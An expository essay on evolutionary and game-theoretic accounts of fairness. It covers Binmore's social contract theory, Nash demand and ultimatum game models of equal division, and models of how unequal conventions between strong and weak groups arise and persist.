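To compare Adam's gain with Eve's, they need a rate of exchange between the two. Binmore provides one by giving each of them a positive number called a social index, *w*A for Adam and *w*E for Eve. Only the ratio between the two matters. The egalitarian solution is the efficient outcome at which

Adam's gain / *w*A = Eve's gain / *w*E,

and the utilitarian solution makes the following sum as large as possible:

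Adam's payoff / *w*A + Eve's payoff / *w*E.

So far both indices have been 1. *Egalitarian and Utilitarian Social Contracts* (2010), a blog post about Binmore's book, works through a case in which one unit of one player's payoff is worth two of the other's. If Adam's index is 2 and Eve's is 1, the utilitarian solution moves to location 3, where the weighted total is highest (16/2 + 34 = 42). The egalitarian solution moves to a point between locations 7 and 8, which Adam and Eve can reach by meeting at location 8 five days a week and at location 7 on the other two. His average gain is then about 34.3 and hers about 17.1. Raising Adam's index from 1 to 2 thus increases his gain from 24 to 34.3 under the egalitarian rule but reduces it from 36 to 12 under the utilitarian one.

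Binmore argues that people can judge a division fair even when one party gains twice as much as the other, though few would call it egalitarian. Psychologists have found in experiments that people think a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to their worth, an idea that goes back to Aristotle.

Within a family, the indices reflect how closely people are related. Outside it, Binmore thinks people pick them up by imitating those they admire, so the indices vary between cultures and situations. His examples do not make clear how rank affects the indices. In the lecture, he predicts that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to take a smaller share. But he also mentions that an eighteenth-century poor relation who took too much of a favourite dish would be in trouble.

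He is clearer about the long run, in which he expects the indices to drift until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash bargaining solution. In the Meeting Game, this happens when Adam's index is one and a half times Eve's, because 30/1.5 = 20/1. Everyone then regards location 7 as fair, which is also the outcome Adam would have got by hard bargaining.

Power also affects the outcome through the status quo. If both indices stay at 1 but Adam becomes better at managing alone, so that he gets 14 instead of 4 without a deal, equal gains now lead to location 7, where each gains 20. Location 7 is also the outcome if he instead becomes able to punish Eve for refusing, so that she gets −8 instead of 2 without a deal. Each then gains 30, although Eve's payoff has fallen from 26 to 22. The utilitarian solution stays at location 8 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the status quo.

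Binmore accepts that fairness norms balance power rather than replace it. Ślepowroński, drawing on earlier critics, objects that this allows status to influence what counts as fair, which Rawls designed his veil to prevent. But Binmore is trying to describe how people judge fairness, whereas Rawls is concerned with how they should. If Binmore's description is right, someone with a low index and a miserable status quo can get very little from a norm that everyone, including that person, sincerely considers fair.

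### Objections and replies

Seabright's main objection concerns how closely foragers watched one another. If they watched closely enough to catch most cheats, they also met often enough to bargain directly, and anyone with scruples would have lost out to rivals who bargained for all they could get. If they watched less closely, someone who found honey could eat some and hide the rest, and much of their cooperation would have collapsed. Seabright thinks people cooperated anyway because they were disposed to repay kindness and avenge cheating even when doing so left them worse off.

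Binmore replies that our ancestors became fair before they had enough language to negotiate. He also doubts that watching the neighbours is much of a burden, because people in the small village where he lived enjoyed it. His point about language answers half of the objection well, because it explains why a substitute for negotiation would have been useful. But it doesn't explain why the substitute had to involve an imagined exchange of identities, since seniority or "first come, first served" could also have settled disputes without words.

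In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, Gintis (2006) objects that the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. Like Seabright, he thinks evolution has given people a real taste for reciprocity. Binmore answers that Gintis's standard would rule out every non-random strategy for a repeated game, and that populations can drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. He adds that generosity in the laboratory often fades with practice. In experiments where people can contribute to a common fund, about 90% end up giving nothing. If Gintis and Seabright are right, some strong people would repay kindness from the weak even with no chance that their positions will be reversed.

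Sugden doubts that fairness norms work in any special way. When two drivers reach a crossroads, the first to arrive usually goes first. Each follows this convention because he expects others to, and breaking it comes to seem unfair, without anyone imagining himself as the other driver. In his reply, Binmore notes that the philosopher Brian Skyrms holds a similar view. Binmore says he believes Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something real about how human fairness works, but this only restates the disagreement.

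Ślepowroński accepts the evolutionary story for the sake of argument but questions how Binmore wants to use it. Binmore often warns against applying the habits of small groups to whole societies, yet he hopes reformers will use the original position on a large scale. He also says little about how fairness compares with markets, law or hierarchy as a way of coordinating people. The comparison with hierarchy is especially difficult for his theory because, in his own account, fairness evolved where there was no leader to make the choice. In the earlier lecture, Binmore advises reformers to work with the standards of comparison people already have. This might make reforms easier to accept, but it would also preserve existing inequalities of power within them.

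### Whether the last step is explained or assumed

Binmore argues that imagining oneself in bad luck is close to imagining being someone else. People want different things when they are tired and hungry than when they are well fed, so planning for a hungry day is a little like planning for another person. Planning also involves averaging over the people one might turn out to be, much as caring for a family involves averaging over its members. Evolution only had to replace one of those possible selves with a person in another body.

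This makes it plausible that our ancestors could imagine being someone else, but it does not explain why doing so would have benefited them. Selection favours planning for a day without food because Adam himself goes hungry if he fails to plan, whereas Eve is the one who suffers if he fails to imagine being her. He may well have a high chance of being unlucky, but he has no chance of becoming Eve, so imagining her position can benefit him only indirectly, for example by helping them settle on an arrangement that is better for him than a quarrel. Many other rules would do this too, including the one under which Eve puts up with a hawk in every third round.

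Binmore calls his account of how the habit spread a guess, and Seabright objects that there is "no model, no evolutionary argument" for why a gene for such reasoning would have spread. The best evidence is indirect. Foragers in very different places have similar sharing norms, and the equity experiments fit the egalitarian formula. But rival theories also predict proportional shares. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* derives them from people's freedom to choose their partners, which also determines the proportions that bargaining theory leaves open. Binmore explains why people would insure themselves against bad luck, but he largely assumes the step from imagining themselves unlucky to imagining themselves as someone else.

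If people did take this step, it could extend protection to those whose position the strong will never occupy, because the exchange of identities is imaginary. But Binmore rejects any natural duty to comply, so the strong would have a reason to comply only while others could make trouble for them if they didn't.

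## Bargaining games in which anyone may end up in either role

In Binmore's account, prehistoric bargainers reach a fair division by imagining themselves in each other's place. Other theorists have asked whether equal shares can evolve even if nobody does this or thinks about fairness. In their models, simple strategies compete in a population where the same person may end up on either side of a bargain, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common.

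### Demands of 3, 5 and 7

The Nash demand game has a great many stable divisions between two players. To see which one a whole population would settle on, O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, uses a version with 10 units to divide and only three possible demands. Players meet at random, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. A player's payoffs are:

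| Own demand | Partner demands 3 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

When two particular people divide 10, a split of 7 and 3 is as stable as 5 and 5. But in a single population, where everyone draws partners from the same pool and nothing marks out who should get the 7, half is the only demand that everyone can make without giving anyone a reason to change. If everyone demands 3, a newcomer who demands 7 gets it every time. If everyone demands 7, they all get nothing, and a newcomer who demands 3 does better. If everyone demands 5, a newcomer who demands 3 gets only 3, and one who demands 7 gets nothing.

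The other stable outcome is a mixture of 3s and 7s. Someone who demands 3 always gets 3, while someone who demands 7 succeeds only against a partner who demands 3. The two do equally well when 3/7 of the population demand 3 and 4/7 demand 7, because 7 × 3/7 = 3. A lone newcomer who demanded 5 would average only about 2.1, so a few such people would not spread. (O'Connor describes the low demanders as the majority in mixtures of this kind. That would be true with demands of 4 and 6, but it isn't with 3 and 7.)

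The mixture is wasteful. In about a third of meetings, both people demand 7 and get nothing, and in another 18% both demand 3 and leave 4 units unclaimed. The average pair gets 6 of the 10 units, whereas two people who each demand half get all 10.

This waste is why selection usually leads to the half split. Demanding 5 earns more than demanding 3 as long as fewer than 40% of people demand 7. If the population starts with equal numbers of each type, the 3s average 3, the 5s about 3.3 and the 7s about 2.3. The 7s therefore become rarer, which makes it safer to demand 5, and the 5s eventually take over. Even in the mixture, the 5s would earn the most if they replaced enough of the 7s to make up just over 17% of the population. The philosopher Brian Skyrms ran simulations of this kind for his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) reports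 that the half split evolved from a larger share of starting points in these simulations than the mixture did.

O'Connor adds that equal division becomes more likely when people tend to meet others who behave as they do, as neighbours often might, because two people who demand 5 do well together, unlike two who demand 7. In the 3-5-7 game, if people meet their own type more than about 17% of the time and a random partner otherwise, even a single person who demands 5 does better than the rest of the mixture.

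In this model, an equal split prevails because two strangers can agree on it without first deciding which of them should get more, not because anyone treats fairness as insurance. The argument would no longer work if they could decide that by which of two groups each belonged to.

### Landlords who are sometimes tenants

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modeled bargaining between two different populations, such as landlords and tenants. His bargainers know about some recent deals and usually make whatever demand would have done best against them, but occasionally they make a random one. A run of random demands can shift everyone from one customary division to another, and Young worked out which custom would prevail in the long run if such demands were very rare.

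If the populations stay separate, the stable division depends on how well informed each side is and how willing it is to risk the deal, so one side can end up with more. But if people who are usually landlords are sometimes tenants, the stable division is fifty-fifty, because the same kinds of people bargain on both sides and neither side has a lasting advantage in information or willingness to take risks.

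This result is the most encouraging one for the role-reversal argument in the demand game, because it requires only some exchange of roles, not an equal chance of being in each. However, it applies to the very long run. When random demands are rare, an unequal custom might last for many generations before enough of them occur together to overturn it.

### Why an even chance of either role is not enough

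In the ultimatum game, giving everyone an even chance of being the responder next time does not by itself make proposers generous.

A responder gains exactly what the proposer gives up, whereas a hungry neighbour gains more from meat than the giver loses. The benefit *b* therefore equals the cost *c*, and the threshold *c* / (*b* + *c*) is one half. People who propose half the time and respond half the time only break even by adopting a norm of fair offers, because they average half the money whether everyone offers 50% or everyone offers 1%.

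Proposers who keep the norm also get no protection when they become responders, because a stranger making them an offer doesn't know how generous they were. Responders who accept everything earn more than those who refuse low offers, and once most responders accept everything, the stingiest proposers do best. Selection therefore pushes offers towards zero, even though the chance of reversal is 50%.

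Models therefore need another assumption to produce fair offers. The three best-known candidates are that players can look for another partner, that they can gain a reputation for refusing low offers, and that strategies spread with some randomness.

### Random roles and the freedom to leave

In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard modelled a responder who can refuse an offer and bargain with someone else. Debove, Baumard and André (2015) explain the result in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*. After a refusal, both people return to the pool to look for new partners, and the proposer in each new pair is chosen at random.

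Let the sum be 1 and let *p* be the offer that people in this population usually make and accept. In her next encounter, the responder has an even chance of keeping 1 − *p* as the proposer or receiving *p* as the responder. On average she can expect

½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½,

whatever *p* is. She has to wait for it, so let *d* be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that measures how much of its value the next encounter keeps after the delay. Refusing is then worth *d*/2. She does best to accept any offer of at least *d*/2 and refuse anything lower. The proposer does best to offer exactly *d*/2, because he then keeps 1 − *d*/2, which is more than the *d*/2 he could expect if she refused and he had to start again.

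If waiting reduces the value of the next encounter by a fifth, *d* is 0.8 and the offer is 40%. If it reduces the value by only a twentieth, the offer is 47.5%. As *d* approaches 1, offers approach half. Where new partners are so hard to find that *d* is 0.2, responders have to accept 10%.

This result depends on role reversal, but in a different way from the Melians' appeal to Athens. The proposer offers *d*/2 because the responder might become a proposer, and he need not fear becoming a responder himself. If the usual offer in a population is 10%, a responder rejects it because she may soon be a proposer and keep 90%. Even a proposer who knew that he would always propose would have to offer *d*/2, provided that his partners had an even chance of proposing elsewhere.

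Debove and colleagues compare the model to one that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which the same two people take turns making offers until they agree. Let *x* be the share that whoever is proposing can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth *dx* to her now, so the current proposer has to offer her *dx*. He keeps

*x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1 / (1 + *d*).

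The responder gets *d* / (1 + *d*), or 44% when *d* is 0.8, which also approaches half as *d* approaches 1. Neither person can go elsewhere in Rubinstein's game, so the freedom to find other partners is not necessary as long as a responder can turn a refusal into a chance to propose in some other way.

A responder in a laboratory ultimatum game can neither leave for another partner nor make a counteroffer, so neither model directly explains why she refuses low offers there. To apply the models, one would have to assume that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where refusing does lead to another chance. Debove and colleagues also stress that the 2011 result depends heavily on roles being assigned at random in each encounter. If physical strength decides who proposes, someone who is weak in one encounter will probably be weak in the next, and her prospects elsewhere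 will be worse than her partner's.

### A reputation for refusing

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, obtained fair offers by letting proposers find out what responders had accepted before. Each simulated player has a usual offer, *p*, and a minimum demand, *m*. A proposer offers *p* unless he knows that the responder once accepted less, in which case he offers that lower amount. Proposers also occasionally offer slightly less than *p*, which helps reveal who will accept less.

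Refusing an offer still loses the responder money at the time. But a responder who accepts a low offer may receive more low offers from people who hear about it, while one with a record of refusing gets better offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, call this mechanism commitment, because responders benefit from being the sort of person who refuses, not from the refusal itself. Proposers don't need complete information for it to work. If tougher responders get somewhat better offers on average, the population can move to a state in which proposers benefit from making substantial offers even when they know nothing about their partner.

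This explains why offers might rise well above zero, but not why they should stop at half. Nowak and colleagues' simulations allow only strategies in which *p* + *m* is at most 1, so nobody may demand more as a responder than he would keep as a proposer. Someone who offers 60% and keeps 40%, for example, cannot demand 60% as a responder. If reputation pushes demands up and offers rise to meet them, the two can't both pass 50%.

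Akdeniz and van Veelen removed the restriction and gave proposers a fixed probability of knowing the responder's minimum demand. When the probability is zero, responders gain nothing by demanding more, and offers are low. As it rises, minimum demands rise and offers follow. When proposers always know the minimum, the bargaining advantage reverses. A proposer does best to match any demand that leaves him something, just as a responder in the ordinary game does best to accept any positive offer. Equal division is not a special outcome at any probability. Akdeniz and van Veelen think offers above half are unlikely in practice because proposers can commit themselves more easily than responders can, but their model does not include this difference.

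Role reversal enters Nowak and colleagues' model mainly through the restriction, which makes sense only if the same person both proposes and responds. The reputation mechanism doesn't need role reversal, since someone who was always a responder would also benefit from being known to refuse low offers. This reputation would not necessarily benefit anyone else. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that commitment in the ultimatum game just helps people get a larger share of a fixed sum.

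### Noise

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that fairness could evolve without reputation or new partners. In their simulated populations of 100 players, everyone plays everyone else once in each role. When selection is weak, chance strongly influences which strategies spread. New strategies also occasionally appear at random.

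In Harvard's news article about the research, *When fairness prevails*, David Rand explains that a fair newcomer in a selfish population does badly, because others accept his generous offers while he refuses their low ones. If success always decided who got copied, fairness would die out at once. When luck plays a large enough part in who gets copied, fairness sometimes becomes common anyway, and being fair is then an advantage because so many people refuse low offers. The researchers also had hundreds of online volunteers play the ultimatum game and asked them how easily people in their communities could tell who was successful. Those who reported more uncertainty played more fairly, although this is only a correlation.

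The result does not support the role-reversal argument, although the article's emphasis on uncertainty makes it sound as if it does. Rand's players are uncertain about who is doing well, and therefore whom to copy, but not about their future position, since each is certain to play both roles equally often.

Akdeniz and van Veelen also think most of the effect comes from the way the simulation introduces new strategies. It draws new offers and minimum demands evenly from 0 to 100%, so they average 50%. Selection keeps existing ones much lower, so new ones usually raise the average. Without selection, the average would settle at 50% in any game.

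To reduce this bias, Akdeniz and van Veelen let each new value differ from the old one by at most 10 percentage points. Average offers and demands fell considerably. Making selection very weak could still raise these averages to the levels seen in experiments, but the simulated populations were then quite unlike real ones. Nearly everyone in a population made the same offer at any given moment, and over time that offer moved across almost the whole range. Experiments find substantial variation within populations and much less between them.

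The predicted minimum demands also don't match the data. If refusing never brings a benefit, lower demands always do at least as well as higher ones, so a minimum of zero should be the most common. But when Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from eight studies, they found more responders with minimums between 25% and 50% than below 25%. This counts against every model in which refusing is a mistake that selection hasn't yet removed.

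Some of these models rest on a more respectable idea, that mistakes cost the two sides different amounts. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro. If she would have accepted 2, the proposer loses the 8 he could have kept. Selection therefore removes overly stingy proposers faster than stubborn responders, which pushes offers up a little. Binmore himself used the idea in a 1995 model with John Gale and Larry Samuelson, in which proposers and responders are separate populations and never exchange roles. Akdeniz and van Veelen found that most of the effect in that model also came from biased new strategies.

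### A taste for equal shares

Torsell also uses the demand game, but takes the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Some of his simulated people care only about their own payoff. The others are inequity averse, meaning they dislike having either less or more than the other party. They value an outcome at their own payoff minus a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs.

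Each person plays 50 rounds with one randomly chosen partner. Players begin with random guesses about what the partner will demand, revise them after every round, and choose whatever demand seems best given their preferences. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, they collect these average totals over the 50 rounds:

| Player | With a selfish partner | With an inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 234 | 230 |
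| Inequity-averse | 243 | 240 |

Inequity-averse players earn more with either kind of partner, so they should take over a large population from any starting share above zero. In simulations of 200 people with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, they did so in 990 of 1,000 runs.

Torsell gives two reasons why inequity-averse players do well, using figures from the same 2.5-5-7.5 version. First, two inequity-averse players settle on compatible demands after fewer than 3 rounds on average, while two selfish players need about 6 and waste more of the resource. Second, inequity-averse players are reluctant to make the low demand, so a selfish partner is more likely to give way. Mixed pairs usually settled on equal shares, but the inequity-averse player took the larger share in 7% of them and the selfish player in only 2%.

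The advantage almost vanishes when the unequal demands are 4 and 6. Torsell also notes that the model includes only two types of people and one kind of game, and that inequity aversion might be a handicap in other games. Inequity aversion is also a doubtful explanation for refusals in the ultimatum game. If people refused low offers only because they disliked unequal outcomes, it shouldn't matter who proposed the split, but Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which refusal rates depended on whether a person or a computer made the offer.

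Torsell's players start on equal terms, but they don't take turns in the weaker position. Once a pair settles on a split of 7 and 3, the same player gets the 3 in every remaining round.

### Repeated bargaining in fixed roles

*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* goes further by keeping offerers and accepters in separate populations, so nobody changes roles. The same pair may meet for many rounds. In each round, the offerer offers either half or a small share, say 5%, and the accepter simultaneously demands one of the same two amounts. "Compliers" start with half and then copy the other side's previous choice.

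An offerer who always offers 5% to a compliant accepter gets nothing in the first round, because she demands half, but she then lowers her demand and he keeps 95% in every later round. A fair offerer would keep 50% in every round. If *δ* is the chance that another round will follow, the unfair offerer earns more than the fair one when 0.95*δ* is greater than 0.5. This requires *δ* to be above about 0.53, or an average of just over two rounds. Longer relationships therefore make compliant accepters easier to exploit, whereas they made it easier for two hunters to keep sharing. Accepters who demand half every time can't be exploited this way. Together with compliant offerers, they can keep out a small number of wholly unfair offerers and accepters however long the relationship lasts.

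These results are somewhat fragile. When the offerers were compliers, no pair of fair strategies in the model could keep out accepters who always demanded the small share. Fairness was also less common in the long-run simulations when games were longer. But the fairness that survives comes mainly from accepters who stand firm against responsive offerers, and it does not depend on offerers expecting to become accepters.

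Most ultimatum models give everyone the same chance of proposing. Teixeira, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment*, object that employers, investors and rich countries usually make the offers. They simulated groups in a social network, with one member of each group proposing a division and the others voting on it. Offers were higher when people with few connections usually proposed, and much lower when the best connected did.

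## Bargaining when one side is always stronger

A responder who may be the proposer next time has a reason to refuse a low offer. Most job applicants cannot expect to switch roles, because someone who turns down one employer will still be an applicant at the next interview. When roles are permanent, offers can fall almost to nothing even if the responder is free to go elsewhere.

Suppose a woman is always the responder, and every proposer she meets offers her a share *p*. If she refuses, the next proposer will also offer her *p*, but the delay reduces its value to *dp*, where *d* is again the fraction of value left after waiting for another encounter. She therefore does best to accept anything above *dp*. If the usual offer is 40% and *d* is 0.8, a proposer can lower his offer to 32%. Once 32% is usual, he can lower it to 25.6%, and after ten such cuts the offer is about 4%. Proposers can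 profitably cut any offer above zero, because *p* = *dp* only when *p* is zero.

In these models, the responder meets proposers one at a time. She may have thousands to choose from, but they all have the same reason to offer little. She would do much better if two of them had to bid for her at the same time.

### Groups that can tell each other apart

In the Nash demand game, neither side has an advantage to begin with, and a single population usually ends up sharing equally. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) examined what happens when people can see which of two groups a partner belongs to. Its 50 "dark" and 50 "light" simulated agents each demanded 30, 50 or 70% of a sum. Colour had no effect on ability. Agents remembered up to 20 past demands and usually made the demand that would have done best against past opponents of the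 current opponent's colour, but a fifth of the time they chose at random.

In one run, nearly everyone shared equally with everyone else. In another, after 225 periods, agents shared equally with their own colour, but dark agents took 70% when they met light ones. In a third, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light agents, who were also in constant conflict with one another. Chance alone determined which colour dominated.

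Such a custom lasts because each side's demand is the best reply to the other's. A light agent gains by asking for half only if at least 13 of the 20 dark opponents he remembers demanded less than 70%.

An equal custom is still harder to upset than an unequal one. If a dark agent remembers six light opponents who demanded half and fourteen who demanded 30%, he does slightly better by demanding half than by demanding 70%, since he gets 50% every time instead of 49% on average. To upset an equal custom, at least nine of an agent's 20 remembered opponents would have to demand 70%. This fits a mathematical result Axtell and colleagues report, that equal sharing prevails in the very long run if random demands are rare enough. But a population may never reach that point. Even with only ten agents of each colour and memories of ten demands, escapes from a class system were too rare for them to study.

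Agents in this model cannot change colour. O'Connor describes later work by Mihaela Popa and colleagues in which agents can change colour, and the unequal customs disappear because anyone in the badly treated group joins the other one. Unequal customs also become less likely when people often misidentify each other's group. Powerful groups therefore have an incentive to adopt marks that are hard to copy. O'Connor mentions sumptuary laws, which aimed to stop oppressed racial groups from dressing like privileged ones.

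Freedom to change groups is a form of role reversal that protects the weak by letting them move up, even if the people at the top don't fear moving down.

### A better position if talks fail

Groups often differ in how well they can manage without a deal. Theorists represent this by giving one group a higher payoff when the two demands are incompatible. Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and everyone in the other group demands either 5 or 6. Someone who gets nothing when talks fail should settle for 4 once more than 20% of the other group demand 6. Someone who gets 3 when talks fail can hold out for 5 until half of the other group demand 6. O'Connor and Justin Bruner found that the group with the better fallback more often gets the larger share. That larger share may in turn improve the group's fallback, and in O'Connor's simulations of this process, one group always ended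 up with a lasting advantage.

In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) showed that only a few members of a group need this advantage for the rest to benefit. In their simplest simulations, two groups of five were identical except that one member of one group had a better fallback. The better that person's fallback, the more often the whole group ended up taking 6 from the other. People who had met the powerful individual became more accommodating towards everyone else in that person's group.

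A few powerful members can give the ordinary members of their group an advantage even if people eventually stay with one partner. In one version, people met at random for 100 rounds and then kept the same partner for good. When the powerful few had a fallback of 4.5, 90% of them ended up demanding 6. So did 31% of the ordinary members of their group, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful. When the pairs were permanent from the start, only the powerful benefited.

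Conversely, people with a good fallback of their own can do badly because of their group. LaCroix and O'Connor give the example of Viola Desmond, a prominent member of the Black community in Nova Scotia. In 1946 she sat in the unofficially white-only section of a theatre and was violently removed. The custom depended on her race, so her own success had not moved her into the stronger position.

### Strong people who always propose

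Permanent advantages have only harmed the weak so far, but the most serious challenge to the role-reversal account is a model in which such advantages hardly matter. The model is part of a wider theory by Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber that human fairness evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with. *Free to choose*, a study of people's motives for changing partners, contrasts choosing partners with "partner control", in which people stay with the same partner and try to change how that partner behaves. For example, two hunters who stop sharing with each other after a betrayal are using partner control.

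In the model by Debove and colleagues, some people are strong and others weak for life, and a strong person who meets a weak one always proposes. When two people of the same strength meet, each is equally likely to propose. Each person has separate offers and minimum demands for strong and weak partners, so the strong can be generous to one another and stingy to the weak. As before, a responder who refuses can wait for someone else.

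The simulated populations started with the strong offering the weak nothing. When new partners were easy to find, these offers rose to nearly half over several thousand generations. This happened even when only 5% of the population were weak, and in populations as small as 50. When new partners were very hard to find, offers stayed very low.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the share of weak people in the population and *s* the offer that a strong person makes to a weak one. A weak person's next partner is weak with probability *x*, and two weak people get half each on average because either may propose. Otherwise her partner is strong and she gets *s*. On average, she can expect

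*x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*s*

from her next encounter. She has to wait for it, so she will accept *d* times this amount, and the strong person offers exactly that. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*dx*/2) / [1 − (1 − *x*)*d*].

The formula gives these offers:

| Weak people in the population | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 | *d* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 42% | 49% |
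| None to deal with | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This matches the pattern Debove and colleagues plot from their own analysis. With equal numbers of strong and weak people, offers approach half as the loss from waiting shrinks. The proportion of weak people has little effect on offers when that loss is close to zero, but a large effect when it is greater. In the bottom row, a weak person can deal only with the strong, so she is in the same position as the woman who meets only proposers.

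A weak person can refuse a poor offer from a strong one because she can wait for another weak person, with whom she will get half on average. If only one person in twenty is weak, she may have to wait through about twenty encounters, but this hardly matters if she loses almost nothing by waiting. Her bargaining power therefore depends on the best deal she can get elsewhere, not on who is stronger in the present encounter.

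In this model, the strong offer nearly half even though they never become weak. Their children may be weak, because strength isn't inherited, but this doesn't give the strong a reason to be generous either. Nobody remembers what a weak person's relatives offered, so a family whose strong members offered less would be treated no worse when its members were weak.

Debove and colleagues also simulated populations in which no two people were equally strong, and responders still got about half on average when partners were easy to find. The very weakest people can get much less than that. If the stronger person always proposes and *d* is 0.99, a similar calculation gives an offer of about 49% to someone stronger than 5% of the population, 37% to someone stronger than 1%, and 9% to someone stronger than one person in a thousand. The weakest person is always the responder, so gets nothing.

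### When the weak cannot do without the strong

The result depends on the weak being able to deal with one another. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness would not evolve if the strong could force people to deal with them or keep the weak apart. They argue that the strong would then have to spend the day guarding partners, which would leave little time to produce anything. That is plausible for a forager who has to watch each partner in person, but less convincing where one guard can watch a hundred people or a law stops them from leaving. Debove and colleagues themselves speculate that difficulty in changing partners might help explain inequality in farming and herding societies, including slavery, and in modern monopolies.

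Divisions also become less fair when the strong contribute something the weak cannot produce among themselves. Suppose a strong and a weak person produce 10 units together, but two weak people produce only 2. A weak person can expect about 1 unit from working with another weak person, so the strong person needs to offer only about 1 of the 10, even if the weak person loses nothing by waiting. Debove and colleagues suggest this is one reason equal sharing is rare in other species, where a strong partner often brings protection or access to food that weak animals can't secure together. They think two physically weak humans, by contrast, can often do as well together as either could with a strong partner.

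*On the evolutionary origins of equity*, a later paper by the same team, models a milder difference, in which some people produce twice as much as others. If partners are easy to find, someone who produces 2 units gets two thirds of what the pair makes, and someone who produces 1 unit gets a third. This may be fair in Aristotle's sense, but it offers very little to people who can produce almost nothing. When partners are hard to find, even the more productive person gets very little if the other one decides the split.

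Experiments give some support to the idea that people look for fair partners. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let people choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness in a version of the dictator game. People usually chose the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one. The preference for fairness was stronger when partners' wealth was liable to change. A rich person who might become poor therefore had more reason to be fair, because their wealth did less to make up for stinginess. But the experiment measured how people choose partners, and doesn't show that the rich become fairer when their wealth is at risk.

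### Why unequal customs outlast better ones

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, argue that a large group of poor people can do worse than a small one, even if the poor can refuse bad deals. They want to explain why unequal customs between classes, ethnic groups, and men and women can last a long time even when the customs are wasteful and no formal institution supports them.

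In the 2017 working version of the paper, a rich and a poor person each propose one of two contracts, and they get nothing unless their proposals match. Suppose the equal contract gives them 5 each, while the unequal one gives the rich person 6 and the poor person 3, for a total of 9 rather than 10. If the unequal contract is the custom, a rich person does better to keep proposing it unless more than 6/11 of the poor propose the equal one. If the equal contract is the custom, a poor person does better to switch to the unequal one once more than 5/8 of the rich propose it.

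With 100 people on each side, it takes 55 poor people to end the unequal custom and 63 rich people to restore it, so the equal custom has the advantage. With 500 poor people and 100 rich ones, it takes 273 poor people to end the unequal custom but still only 63 rich people to restore it. People defy the prevailing custom rarely and independently of one another, so 63 people are very unlikely to defy it at once, and 273 are far less likely to. Over the very long run, the society with more poor people therefore spends most of its time under the unequal custom.

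Everyone in the example is equally willing to defy a custom that is bad for their group, but the larger group needs more acts of defiance at the same time. This differs from the usual problem of people leaving the risks of protest to others.

The result depends on people mostly deviating towards the contract that their own group prefers. Earlier models treated deviations as random mistakes, so the rich could end an unequal custom by accidentally offering the equal contract too often. Hwang and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with history. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which people departed from their best reply about 2% of the time when that reply was the option they preferred, but about 21% of the time when it wasn't.

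Bruner found nearly the opposite effect of group size, according to O'Connor. In his simulations, the smaller group often did worse because its members met outsiders more often and so learned sooner to make cautious demands. The two results are compatible, since Bruner's is about which custom forms and Hwang's is about which one lasts. A small elite may need luck to establish a favourable custom but find it easy to keep.

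The assumption that people act independently is the weakest part of the argument. In an earlier draft, *Institutional Persistence and Change*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2013) acknowledge that a trade union can commit its members to act together, which makes a large class behave more like a small one. They also show that the equal contract prevails if inequality makes the poor defy the custom often enough.

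South Africa is one of their main examples. The real wages of black gold miners did not rise between 1910 and 1970. Strikes became more common in the early 1970s and spread rapidly after the mid-1980s. In response, many employers began raising wages and promoting black workers before the formal negotiations to end apartheid in 1990. The employers had to decide whether their businesses could survive so many strikes, and they could do that without imagining that they might one day be miners themselves.

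In the 2013 draft, families can also move between classes. Children whose parents are both rich or both poor stay in their parents' class. Children of a mixed couple become rich only if their parents' income is above some barrier. Hwang and colleagues show that if the barrier is high enough, the unequal contract prevails in the long run. A high barrier makes the poor class larger, so overturning the custom takes more people.

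People in the model respond only to what others have recently done, and the rich do not consider whether their children might be poor. Yet the model, like the role-reversal account, predicts that societies with more movement between classes will be more equal. The fact that mobile societies tend to be more equal is therefore not enough to show that the rich support fairness as insurance.

### What role reversal adds to the freedom to leave

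The calculation for strong and weak people also works if the strong sometimes have to respond to the weak. With *d* at 0.9, a weak responder gets these offers from a strong proposer:

| How often the strong propose to the weak | 50% are weak | 5% are weak | Almost nobody else is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Three times in four | 43% | 39% | 38% |
| Half the time | 45% | 45% | 45% |

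When half the population are weak, role reversal between strong and weak has very little effect on the offer, as Debove and colleagues also found. Going from no reversal to an even chance of reversal raises the offer by about 4 percentage points. Reducing the loss from changing partners, by raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.99, increases the offer by 8 points even without reversal.

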